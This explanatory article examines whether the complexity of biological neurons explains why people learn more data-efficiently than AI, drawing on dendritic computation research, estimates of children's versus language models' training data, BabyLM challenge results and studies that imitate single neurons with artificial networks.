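# Does the complexity of biological neurons explain why people learn more efficiently than AI?

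## What is the argument from complex neurons to efficient learning?

According to the neuron-complexity argument, people learn efficiently because their brain cells are complex, so AI systems without comparably complex parts will fall short of human ability or reach it late. The argument grew out of an older one about raw computing power, and the two are easy to confuse. Both start from the observation that brain cells are much more complex than the units of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI.

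### Neurons, real and artificial

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can transform these inputs on the way to the cell body, though scientists once thought they only passed them along. When enough synapses on one branch are active at once, the branch can fire a local spike, so the neuron's response depends on how many inputs arrive, which ones arrive together, and where they arrive.

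Most artificial networks leave this out. Their basic unit is the point neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a single nonlinear function:

*y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)*

*Dendritic Computing*, a 2021 review by Acharya, Basu and colleagues, gives an example of what a point neuron cannot do. A neuron has four inputs, for "blue", "orange", "disk" and "square". It should fire for a blue disk or an orange square, but not for an orange disk or a blue square. Call the weights *b*, *o*, *d* and *s*, and the firing threshold *T*. To fire in the first two cases, the neuron needs *b + d > T* and *o + s > T*, which add up to *b + o + d + s > 2T*. To stay silent in the other two, it needs *o + d ≤ T* and *b + s ≤ T*, which add up to *b + o + d + s ≤ 2T*. No set of weights can satisfy both. A neuron with two dendrites can do the task if "blue"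 and "disk" go to one branch, "orange" and "square" go to the other, and each branch responds only when both of its inputs are active. Three point neurons in two layers can also do it, with two standing in for the branches and the third for the cell body. Much of the later dispute is about whether that substitution has any important disadvantages.

The weights are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are passages of text divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and the basic task is to predict the next token.

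People seem to do better than these systems at data efficiency, continual learning and robustness. A learner is more data-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Continual learning means learning new things without losing the old ones, as when a pianist takes up the violin and can still play the piano. Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs are noisy, distorted or deliberately altered. For example, a driver can still recognise a stop sign half covered in snow.

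### From computing power to learning

The older argument began as a reply to forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by asking when computers would match the brain's computing power. Kurzweil estimated that power by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the firing rate. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) objected that this estimate leaves out everything that happens inside the neuron. He argued that local spikes in the dendrites make a single neuron comparable to a small image-recognition network. In his view, this raises the brain's complexity by orders of magnitude and makes a "technological singularity", in which AI outstrips human intelligence, unlikely this century. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found that they needed an artificial network of five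 to eight layers to imitate one simulated rat neuron. The cognitive scientist Jim Davies, in Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021), inferred from this that the brain may have far more computing power than people had thought. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of neuron model. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged 10¹⁵ operations a second probably enough to match the brain's abilities, but noted that treating each neuron as a deep network could suggest about 10²¹.

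Networks of simple units then kept improving. *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a column in The Transmitter, lists passing the bar exam, writing complex programs and proving mathematical theorems among the things they can now do. If simple units are enough for that, complex ones are hardly necessary for raw capability. Theory had supported this view for decades. Given enough units, a two-layer network of point neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Acharya and colleagues therefore conceded that the advantage of dendrites "cannot be expressivity per se", where expressivity means the range of functions a unit or network can implement. But the theorem doesn't limit how many units the network needs, or how many examples it takes to find the right weights, so defenders of dendrites turned to efficiency. Acharya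 and colleagues credit dendrites with better use of resources, better generalisation, internal learning signals and continual learning. One of them, Panayiota Poirazi, considers efficiency an even more important function of dendrites than added computing power, according to the notes to the podcast episode *BI 167 Panayiota Poirazi* from Brain Inspired.

The newer argument did not fully replace the older one, and Segev has made both. "We call for the replacement of the deep network technology," Segev said in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), proposing to replace each simple unit with one that is itself deep. In the same month Segev linked the proposal to learning from less data, according to Israel365 News' *Jerusalem researchers model artificial intelligence on neurons in the human brain* (2021). The hope was that such a network would "recognize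 a cat with fewer examples", though Segev stressed that the team still had to prove this possible. Five years later, a Hebrew University announcement, Steigman's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), reported that human neurons are harder to imitate than those of rats. It quotes Segev as saying that "a single human neuron is itself an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device" and raises the prospect of AI made of deep, neuron-like units. It does not mention learning from fewer examples, so it is closer to the older argument than to the newer one.

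The most prominent person in AI to raise this idea is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain people's advantage in vision or movement, because our ancestors' lives depended on these for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This suggested to him that people simply have a better way of learning. He thought machines could have it too, but mentioned a possible obstacle in passing, without endorsing it. Perhaps "human neurons do more compute than we think", he said, in which case "things might be more difficult".

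### The argument in five steps

Few people set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from remarks like these, it goes as follows.

1. People learn from less data than AI systems, go on learning throughout their lives, and cope better with altered inputs.
2. The complexity of their neurons is the reason.
3. AI built from simple units cannot match this kind of learning.
4. General AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, must match it.
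5. So general AI needs far more computing power, or discoveries that are far off.

The first step looks the safest, at least for language, where Frank (2023) estimated that large models receive up to five orders of magnitude more input than children. It could still fail on a fairer count. A teenager starting driving lessons already has about sixteen years of experience seeing and moving, plus whatever evolution built in. Counting all of this might shrink the gap considerably, though Patel thinks a large gap would remain. The step also combines three strengths that need not go together. A machine could become as robust as a person but still need far more data to learn, and then only part of the argument would hold.

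Step 2 is the causal claim and carries the most weight. The best thing to be said for it is an argument by elimination. Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, point out that the human brain is not the largest, either absolutely or relative to the body, nor the most folded, and suggest that what sets human thought apart may lie in the single cells. But that is an explanation of why people outdo other animals. The gap at issue here is between living things and machines, and The Transmitter notes that a squirrel, too, learns to find its way through the visual world on very little data. Whatever makes human neurons more complex than a rodent's cannot be the whole reason for a strength that rodents share. (A rodent's neurons are themselves far more complex than point neurons, so the squirrel does not refute the broader claim.)

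Another cause that explained the gap would be stronger evidence against step 2. The Transmitter column attributes animals' data efficiency to evolution, which has built solutions into the genome's instructions for wiring a brain. The neuroscientist Benjamin Grewe, interviewed by Nickl in *How AI Can Learn Better* (2026), attributes the gap to AI training, which changes every parameter with every task, as if every synapse in the brain learned from each new task. But Grewe's alternative is inspired by pyramidal cells, the branching neurons of the cerebral cortex, because they combine signals from the senses with signals from higher brain areas. So the training method and the neuron may not be wholly separate explanations, since complex cells might matter because they make a better learning rule possible, regardless of how much computing power they add.

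Taken literally, the claim that simple units cannot match human learning conflicts with the experiment that inspired much of the discussion. Beniaguev and colleagues measured a neuron's complexity by training a network of simple units to imitate it, and they succeeded. Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that if a neuron is like a five-layer network, then a 50-layer image classifier may be equivalent to a chain of ten neurons. On that view, today's networks may already contain something like complex neurons, spread over several layers. A defender of the argument would have to weaken step 3 to say that simple units could match human learning only with an absurd amount of resources, or that existing training methods will not find the right weights. A network of point neurons that learned as quickly as a person from the same data would refute even this weaker claim. Human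 learning cannot settle whether complex neurons are necessary, since it shows only that a brain with them can learn this way.

Whether general AI must learn as people do depends partly on what "general AI" means. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever says that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning, so the thing to build is a mind that can learn any job, like an eager fifteen-year-old. On that definition, step 4 is true almost automatically. If general AI instead means AI that can *do* the work, however it acquired the skill, step 4 faces an economic objection. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never repay the cost of training, but Patel argues that an AI system can, because one expensive round of training serves billions of sessions. Step 4 could still hold if some of the work can't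 be trained for in advance, and Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, present such problems daily. An AI system that did nearly all intellectual work while still learning inefficiently would refute step 4.

The four steps don't establish the conclusion, because "far more" and "far off" are forecasts that need their own evidence. Even if complex neurons do explain why people learn more efficiently, engineers would not have to copy them in full. If a crude version of a dendrite captured most of the benefit, adding it might take little extra computation. There is a hint of this in the 2021 work, where the imitating network ran about 2,000 times faster than the equations it replaced, as Davies reported in Nautilus. A missing discovery could also come soon.

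### Complex, useful, needed

Much writing on the subject conflates three claims: that neurons are complex, that their complexity is useful to the brain, and that a machine needs it too.

The complexity of biological neurons is now hard to deny. In 2026, Attila Losonczy's team recorded dendrites in living mice and found that, in a new environment, some branches changed their activity before the cell body did. Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, who took no part in the study, offered an analogy in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, saying that "a neuron itself is already a neural network." Measures of complexity based on how hard a neuron is to imitate need more careful interpretation. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that Beniaguev and colleagues had compared two models, and that real neurons might be even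 more complex. Behavior that is hard to imitate is also not necessarily useful, just as the eddies in a stream are hard to predict but serve no purpose.

There is better evidence that complex neurons are useful, but much of it concerns something other than how much data a learner needs. In a simulation that Acharya and colleagues describe, Poirazi and Bartlett Mel gave two model cells the same number of trainable weights. The cell with nonlinear branches learned more than 45 times as many patterns as the cell with linear ones. This is a large gain in parameter efficiency, the amount a network can do with a given number of weights, but it doesn't show how many examples either cell would need to learn a general rule. The brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on roughly 20 watts, while a data centre has looser limits on size and power, or none. A researcher interviewed by the Sainsbury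 Wellcome Centre described dendrites as a way for the brain to solve the same problem with fewer resources under those limits.

Neither of the other claims implies that a machine needs such complexity. In Carlsmith's analogy, a builder wants to bridge a river with bricks and knows of only one existing bridge, which is made of steel. The builder can work out how many bricks would match the steel, and that many would be enough, but fewer might also do. Similarly, we know from the brain that complex neurons are sufficient for human learning, but not whether they are necessary. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Quanta Magazine that it was "an open question" whether deep units would give AI any computational advantage, and that the work of Beniaguev and colleagues had laid the foundation for testing it. To test for an advantage in data efficiency, researchers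 could train a network of point neurons and a dendritic network, whose units have several nonlinear branches, on the same examples with the same computing budget, and see which reaches a given level of performance first.

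## How much more data do language models need than children?

A leading language model trains on tens of thousands to millions of times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up. The ratio depends on the model and on the childhood, and the gap shrinks or even reverses if everything a child sees counts as data too. This ratio compares how much data people and models receive, which may differ from how much they need. The best evidence about need comes from experiments that train models on only as many words as a child hears.

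### Counting words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is 11.7 million words a year and 210 million by the age of 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. A word is usually slightly more than one token, but the difference is too small to matter here. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap "close to a million fold". A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much data as a person with 200 million. The ratio is 200,000 for 40 trillion tokens and 500,000 for 100 trillion.

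The ratio reaches a million only if a model trains on 200 trillion tokens. That is within Patel's range, but far above the known figures for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Samuel Knoche's LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) lists figures from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. For these models, "a million fold" overstates the gap by a factor of 5 to 14. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the ratio for the strongest models is a guess.

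The amount of language people encounter is also uncertain. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds. At the upper end, a child who hears about a million words a month and later reads two or three books a week encounters 400 million words by age 20. At the lower end, a child who grows up with little language hears about 100,000 words a month, or some 30 million by age 20. Frank estimated a gap of four or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between children and the models of the time, such as Chinchilla, which trained on a trillion tokens. For the most literate adults, the gap was at least three orders of magnitude. Llama 4 Scout trained on 40 times as much text as Chinchilla, so the same comparison now gives a gap 40 times as large.

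These are extrapolations from samples, and so is the figure that many researchers use for children. In 2017 Gilkerson and colleagues estimated how much adult speech surrounds children between the ages of 2 and 48 months. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses that study to give a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. If the rate stays the same, a child has heard 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. Even the top of the yearly range is well below Patel's 11.7 million, though Patel also counts reading.

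| Words a person receives | Ratio at 10 trillion tokens | At 40 trillion | At 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Frank, little language, age 20) | 330,000 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| 100 million (Warstadt and colleagues, age 12) | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| 200 million (Patel, age 18) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million (Frank, keen reader, age 20) | 25,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |

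Frank points out that children who hear far less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. A typical child therefore hears more words than that ability requires, so ratios in the table based on a typical childhood may understate how efficiently people learn.

However, these ratios don't strictly measure data efficiency, because people and models end up with different amounts of knowledge. Gwern observes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a weak language model from 2024 has far broader knowledge than any individual. Nobody knows how few tokens a model would need to learn only what an ordinary adult knows. Developers have had little reason to find out, since adding data was the easier way to improve performance.

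### Adding the senses

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. In a well-known 2024 calculation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child receives in its first four years. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and by 16,000 waking hours. The result is about 1.15 petabytes, or 57 times the 20 terabytes that 10 trillion tokens take up at 2 bytes each.

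Knoche corrects several of these inputs. Judging from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see largely the same scene, so Knoche credits them with 1.2 times the information of one eye, where LeCun had doubled it. Extended to age 12, or about 200 million waking seconds, the calculation becomes:

*1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 300 terabytes*

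Knoche estimates that a leading model's training text contains 20 terabytes of information, assuming 40 trillion tokens at about 4 bits each. By this estimate, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes.

But that comparison measures text and vision differently. The figure of 4 bits per token excludes everything predictable in the text. A token ordinarily takes 16 bits to store, and using that number reduces the factor of 15 to about 4. The retina also compresses what it sends, but Knoche acknowledges that the visual figure still includes much redundancy over longer periods. Gwern considers the raw bitrate meaningless for this reason, and gives the example of someone staring at a computer screen, where hardly anything changes from one second to the next.

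Patel also counts sensory data, but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood, thousands of times fewer than Knoche. They disagree about how many tokens to count for each second of experience. Knoche's figure of 12 million bits a second equals 3 million tokens at 4 bits each, while Patel's total, spread over 18 years of waking life, allows between a few dozen and about a thousand tokens a second. Gwern is closer to Patel, citing attempts to measure the content of images and sound that usually produce estimates of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a childhood provides 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 40 trillion still receives 400 times as much data. Models also train on images, and Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Knoche's post, objects that a fair count would include those.

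People who lack a sense offer a way to check whether sensory data explains fast learning, without having to convert pictures into tokens. Byrnes argues that people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as smart and competent as everyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Gwern thinks that their language skills suffer, but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. If so, the terabytes of data arriving through the eyes can't explain why people learn quickly.

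The strength of this argument depends on what share of the data is visual. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that it is above 99 percent. That would leave a blind child with less than 3 of the 300 terabytes, which is less information than a model gets from text. Knoche guesses that the other senses together might carry about as much as vision, in which case a blind child would lose only half. Touch and hearing may also teach a blind child much of what sight teaches others. The evidence shows that learners don't need vision in particular, but it doesn't show that they could do without any kind of rich experience.

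Patel extends the argument to words, saying that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. But signed conversation is language too, and Patel gives no figure for how much of it they take in.

### Training models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, avoids much of this guesswork by limiting the amount of text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a corpus of speech to children, other dialogue, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, though entrants may now use other text within the same limit. The models are ordinary artificial networks, so the competition shows how well simple units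 can learn language from about as many words as a child hears.

The match with childhood is only approximate. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) linked better scores to more computation and more passes over the training text. Since 2025 the organisers have therefore limited exposure to ten times the size of the corpus, which still lets a model read a billion words in the larger track. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, consider such repetition an advantage over infants, who hear their input only once. Gwern notes that children will watch the same video hundreds of times, which makes the contrast a little less stark.

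Models do best at basic grammar. The main test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Bazin and colleagues treat about 90 percent as human level. The best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but did worse than it on broader tests of language understanding. A model therefore does not need anything like 100,000 times a child's data to recognise grammatical sentences, so most of the text in a huge corpus must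 contribute something else.

The training method could matter more than the amount of text. GPT-2, an older design that learns only by predicting the next word, scored 75 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. ELC-BERT, which learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, scored 80 percent after 10 million. ELC-BERT therefore did better on this test with a tenth of the data, and it has nothing like a dendrite. Some of the improvement may have come from extra computation, because ELC-BERT competed in 2023, when the rules allowed unlimited passes through the training text.

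Less common constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The boy who is laughing is tall" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front and leave the first in place. Children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words, according to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite. GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance at forming questions, and those trained on 50 million did no better than those trained on 10 million. In a test of which rules models prefer, most entries in the first challenge relied on superficial patterns, such as whether "the" comes before "a", when they could have used grammatical ones.

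The 2026 results show how uneven the models' abilities are. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, used an autonomous AI research system to develop the model that led the 10-million-word track on 8 September. They compared two of their own models with eight from other teams:

- On BLiMP, the ten models scored between 67 and 73 percent.
- On keeping track of objects, they scored between 17 and 29 percent. A typical problem of this kind is to say where a key is after someone has moved it from a drawer to a box. With five possible answers, as in the 2025 version of the test, guessing would score 20.
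- On judging everyday physical actions, they scored between 36 and 41 percent, where guessing would score 37.5.

Training on more text does not remove every weakness either. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry in 2025 beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline.

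Researchers interpret these results differently. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in a cognitively plausible way. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still require "inhuman amounts of data". Both are partly right, because the models come close to people on common grammar but fail on rarer constructions.

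The failures probably do not all have the same cause. Missing experience could explain much of a model's trouble with objects and physical actions, because the model has only read about things like keys and drawers. It is a less likely explanation for the errors in forming questions, because nothing a child sees shows which "is" to move. Those errors are more likely to come from the learner itself, whether from its training method, its built-in assumptions or its units.

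Children may learn quickly because their material comes in a helpful order, from simple to complex. Many BabyLM entrants have tried this with language models, sorting text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. Warstadt and colleagues found these attempts "largely unsuccessful" in 2023, with modest improvements in some cases. The approach was still the most popular in 2025, but changes to the architecture or the training objective worked better. Methods that adapt to the model as it learns have had more effect. One of the 2025 winners concentrated training on the words that the model predicted least well.

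The kind of text has also made little consistent difference. Bazin and colleagues point to GPT-2 models that got the same score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, whether they trained on 4.3 million words from transcripts of conversations with children or from Wikipedia. But in another study, GPT-2 did better with child-oriented text than with Wikipedia.

Adding pictures or conversation has not closed the gap so far. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report that no entry in the image-and-text track ever beat the organisers' baselines. No entry that learned from a teacher model's feedback outperformed the best text-only entries. These results are only weak evidence against the value of a child's richer experience, because captioned photographs are a poor imitation of seeing and handling things, few teams took part, and one of the studies to which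 Charpentier and colleagues gave an award suggests that the supplied image data held the models back.

### The data for each added skill

Patel argues that models still need more data than people to learn new skills, even if their initial training on trillions of tokens is treated as a one-off equivalent of evolution and childhood. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. But according to Patel, AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, and the skills can be as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. The experts write example solutions, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning.

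Models also repeat each exercise far more than people do. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt. Patel sees the same pattern in robotics. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended tasks.

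A 16-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours, and 20 hours of driving practice add little to that total. Patel claims that self-driving systems have needed at least three or four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times) more than this. Knoche reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system switched on, and that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours for Tesla and 7 million for Waymo, or about 3,600 and 70 times the teenager's waking life. These figures don't measure training data, because Tesla need not train on every mile and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated ones. Still, Patel's claim fits Tesla's total much better than Waymo's, and counting the teenager's whole waking life instead of only the 20 hours of practice removes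 most of the apparent gap.

The evidence about office skills is also indirect. Job advertisements for experts show what companies are willing to pay for, but not how many examples a model needs to become competent. A company that sells a model to millions of customers wants it to be reliable on every variant of a task, so it may buy many more examples than that. A more direct test would be to give an educated person and a trained model the same few examples of an unfamiliar skill and compare their progress.

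Models can learn surprisingly well from examples in the prompt. Knoche points out that a leading model will often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Patel's point about hundreds of experts concerns training, which is a different kind of learning because it changes the model's weights, while a prompt does not.

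Models trained on about as many words as a child hears mostly cannot learn from examples in a prompt. The BabyLM organisers considered testing such models with prompts in 2025, but found that they do not learn this way reliably enough. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the BabyLM limit. Children who have heard far fewer words can learn a new game from an explanation.

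## How complex is a single human neuron?

A single human neuron can perform computations that would take several point neurons, but nobody knows how many. The best-known figure, about 1,000 artificial units for one cell, comes from a simulated rat neuron. A better-designed model has since matched that simulation with less than a thousandth of the parameters. Human cells are harder to imitate than rat cells in simulations, but a small artificial network predicts both well. None of these results measures how fast a neuron learns.

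### How a branch computes

When a signal reaches an excitatory synapse, one that makes the neuron more likely to fire, channels open in the dendrite and let in a small current, which raises the voltage nearby. Signals that arrive close together in place and time add up. If this were all that happened, a branch would compute little more than the weighted sum that a point neuron computes.

NMDA receptors change this. They are channels that pass much current only if the voltage around them is already raised, because magnesium ions otherwise block them. In a standard formula, the unblocked share *B* depends on the voltage *V*, in millivolts:

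*B = 1 / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−0.08V))*

The number 0.08 sets how steeply the receptors respond to voltage. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) used this value for its simulated rat cell. At −70 millivolts, roughly the resting level, only 1.3 percent of the current can flow, compared with 13 percent at −40 and 42 percent at −20. A cluster of active synapses can therefore set off a chain reaction, in which current raises the voltage, the higher voltage unblocks more receptors, and these let in more current. The result is an NMDA spike, one kind of local spike. The same number of signals scattered across the tree may never start one. NMDA current also fades slowly, with a time constant of 70 milliseconds in that simulation, compared with 3 for the faster channels, so signals that arrive tens of milliseconds apart can still reinforce each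 other.

To test whether branches work separately, Polsky, Mel and Schiller stimulated pairs of points on the thin dendrites of rat neurons. They reported in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells* (2004) that signals to nearby points on one branch combined along an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off. Signals to distant points, or to different branches, simply added up.

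That was the first experimental support for an idea that came from simulations. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, had simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They found that they could predict its firing rate by treating each of its several dozen thin end branches as a small unit:

*firing rate = g(a₁s(u₁) + a₂s(u₂) + … + aₙs(uₙ))*

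Here *u₁* is the weighted sum of the inputs on the first branch, *s* is an S-shaped function, *a₁* is that branch's influence on the cell body, and *g* turns the total into a firing rate. This is an ordinary two-layer network with one hidden unit per branch, so on this account a neuron is equivalent to several dozen point neurons.

### What human dendrites add

Researchers get living human neurons from tissue that surgeons remove when treating epilepsy or tumours. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from the dendrites and cell bodies of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the human cortex. They found an unusual local spike, driven by calcium, that was largest when the input only just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger.

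This lets a dendrite compute exclusive-or, responding to either of two inputs but not to both. Either input alone triggers the spike, but together they are too strong and suppress it. A point neuron can't do this, for the same reason that it can't tell blue disks and orange squares from orange disks and blue squares. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole cell as a small logic circuit. The upper dendrite computes exclusive-or, other branches use NMDA spikes to respond only when inputs coincide, and the cell body fires if any of them delivers enough input.

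Gidon's team observed the spikes in real tissue but demonstrated exclusive-or in a computer model based on the recordings. The result also depends on the shape of a single response curve, and an artificial unit whose output rises and then falls as its total input increases can compute exclusive-or too, with almost no extra computation. The finding is therefore good evidence that human dendrites use a richer function than a point neuron does, but only weak evidence that copying them would take much more computation.

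Other studies count how many branches can act independently. In 2018, Eyal and colleagues proposed in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* that a neuron's complexity be measured by the number of NMDA spikes it can produce at once without the spikes interfering with each other. Simulated human cells from layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25, and rat cells 14. The count is deliberately strict, because branches active at different times could also work separately. Shapira and colleagues combine this count with the number of synapses and estimate that the human cell has about ten times the memory capacity of a rodent's. A larger capacity doesn't mean learning from fewer examples, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes.

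### Imitating a rat neuron spike by spike

The two-layer formula predicts how often a cell fires. Predicting when each spike occurs is harder. Beniaguev and colleagues attempted this using a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the simulated cell random signals and trained an artificial network to predict from the same signals, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would spike.

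The team first tried the method on a much simpler simulated neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total, which fades over time, reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. Imitating the rat cell took seven layers of 128 units in the 2020 version of the study, and five to eight layers in the published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). Beniaguev had expected three or four, according to Quanta Magazine.

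Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When the team removed them from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had with them. Even with the receptors, four hidden units were enough to imitate a single branch with nine synapses. One of those units responded best when signals arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The need for more layers seems to come from many such branches interacting in one cell.

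These layers differ from those of an ordinary artificial network in an important way. Training an artificial network can change the weights in all its layers. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that in a neuron only the first layer, which corresponds to the synapses, changes with learning, while the deeper layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. If so, a neuron that takes seven layers to imitate cannot learn everything that a seven-layer network can. (Some researchers think that dendrites themselves change with learning, which would loosen this limit.)

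### Matching the same cell with fewer parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues described their measure of five to eight layers as an upper bound. They had searched only two families of networks, and proving that a cell needs at least five layers would require ruling out every smaller network. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) describe a smaller model in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They suspected that the first network was so large because it had no memory and therefore had to work out the cell's state afresh every millisecond from a stretch of past input. A real cell carries its state forward in its voltages and chemical concentrations. Their model, the ELM neuron, carries its state forward in a handful of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. A small network with one hidden layer updates these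 units from the new input and their previous values. In a second version, the model first adds up the inputs on each branch and passes only the totals to the small network.

Both studies judged their networks by the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose someone picks one millisecond with a spike and one without, at random. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a spike as likelier in the first. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect prediction gives 1, and Spieler and colleagues took 0.991, about what the seven-layer network had achieved, as good enough. The models that reached this standard differed enormously in size:

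| Model of the simulated rat cell | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|
| Original network without memory | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 |

The smallest version has 45 branches with 65 synapses each, which makes 2,925 input weights. These weights are more than half of its parameters, and they are the only kind that a point neuron also has. A point neuron connected to the cell's 1,278 input channels would have 1,278 weights, so the smallest version needs only about four times as many parameters.

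The rat cell is still more complex than a point neuron. The ELM neuron did much worse without its hidden layer, and it needed 10 to 20 memory units to predict accurately. Its single hidden layer also can't be compared directly with the earlier five to eight layers, because information passes through it again at every time step. The branch version works only if the modeller knows which synapses are neighbours, and it performed worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored this. But simply adding the inputs within each branch was enough, as long as the nonlinear step came afterwards. This is close to the two-layer model of 2003, with memory added.

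The figure of 5,329 is also an upper bound, and someone may find a smaller model. The two studies show how much a neuron's apparent complexity depends on the tool used to imitate it. Multiplying the number of neurons in the brain by 1,000 artificial units, or by 10 million parameters, gives a total that partly reflects the inefficiency of the first network.

### Comparing human and rat cells

In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared many different cells by having the same artificial network imitate each one. They treated a cell as more complex if the network did worse at imitating it. The study, published in PNAS in July 2026 under a different title, is the source of the recent claim that human neurons are unusually powerful.

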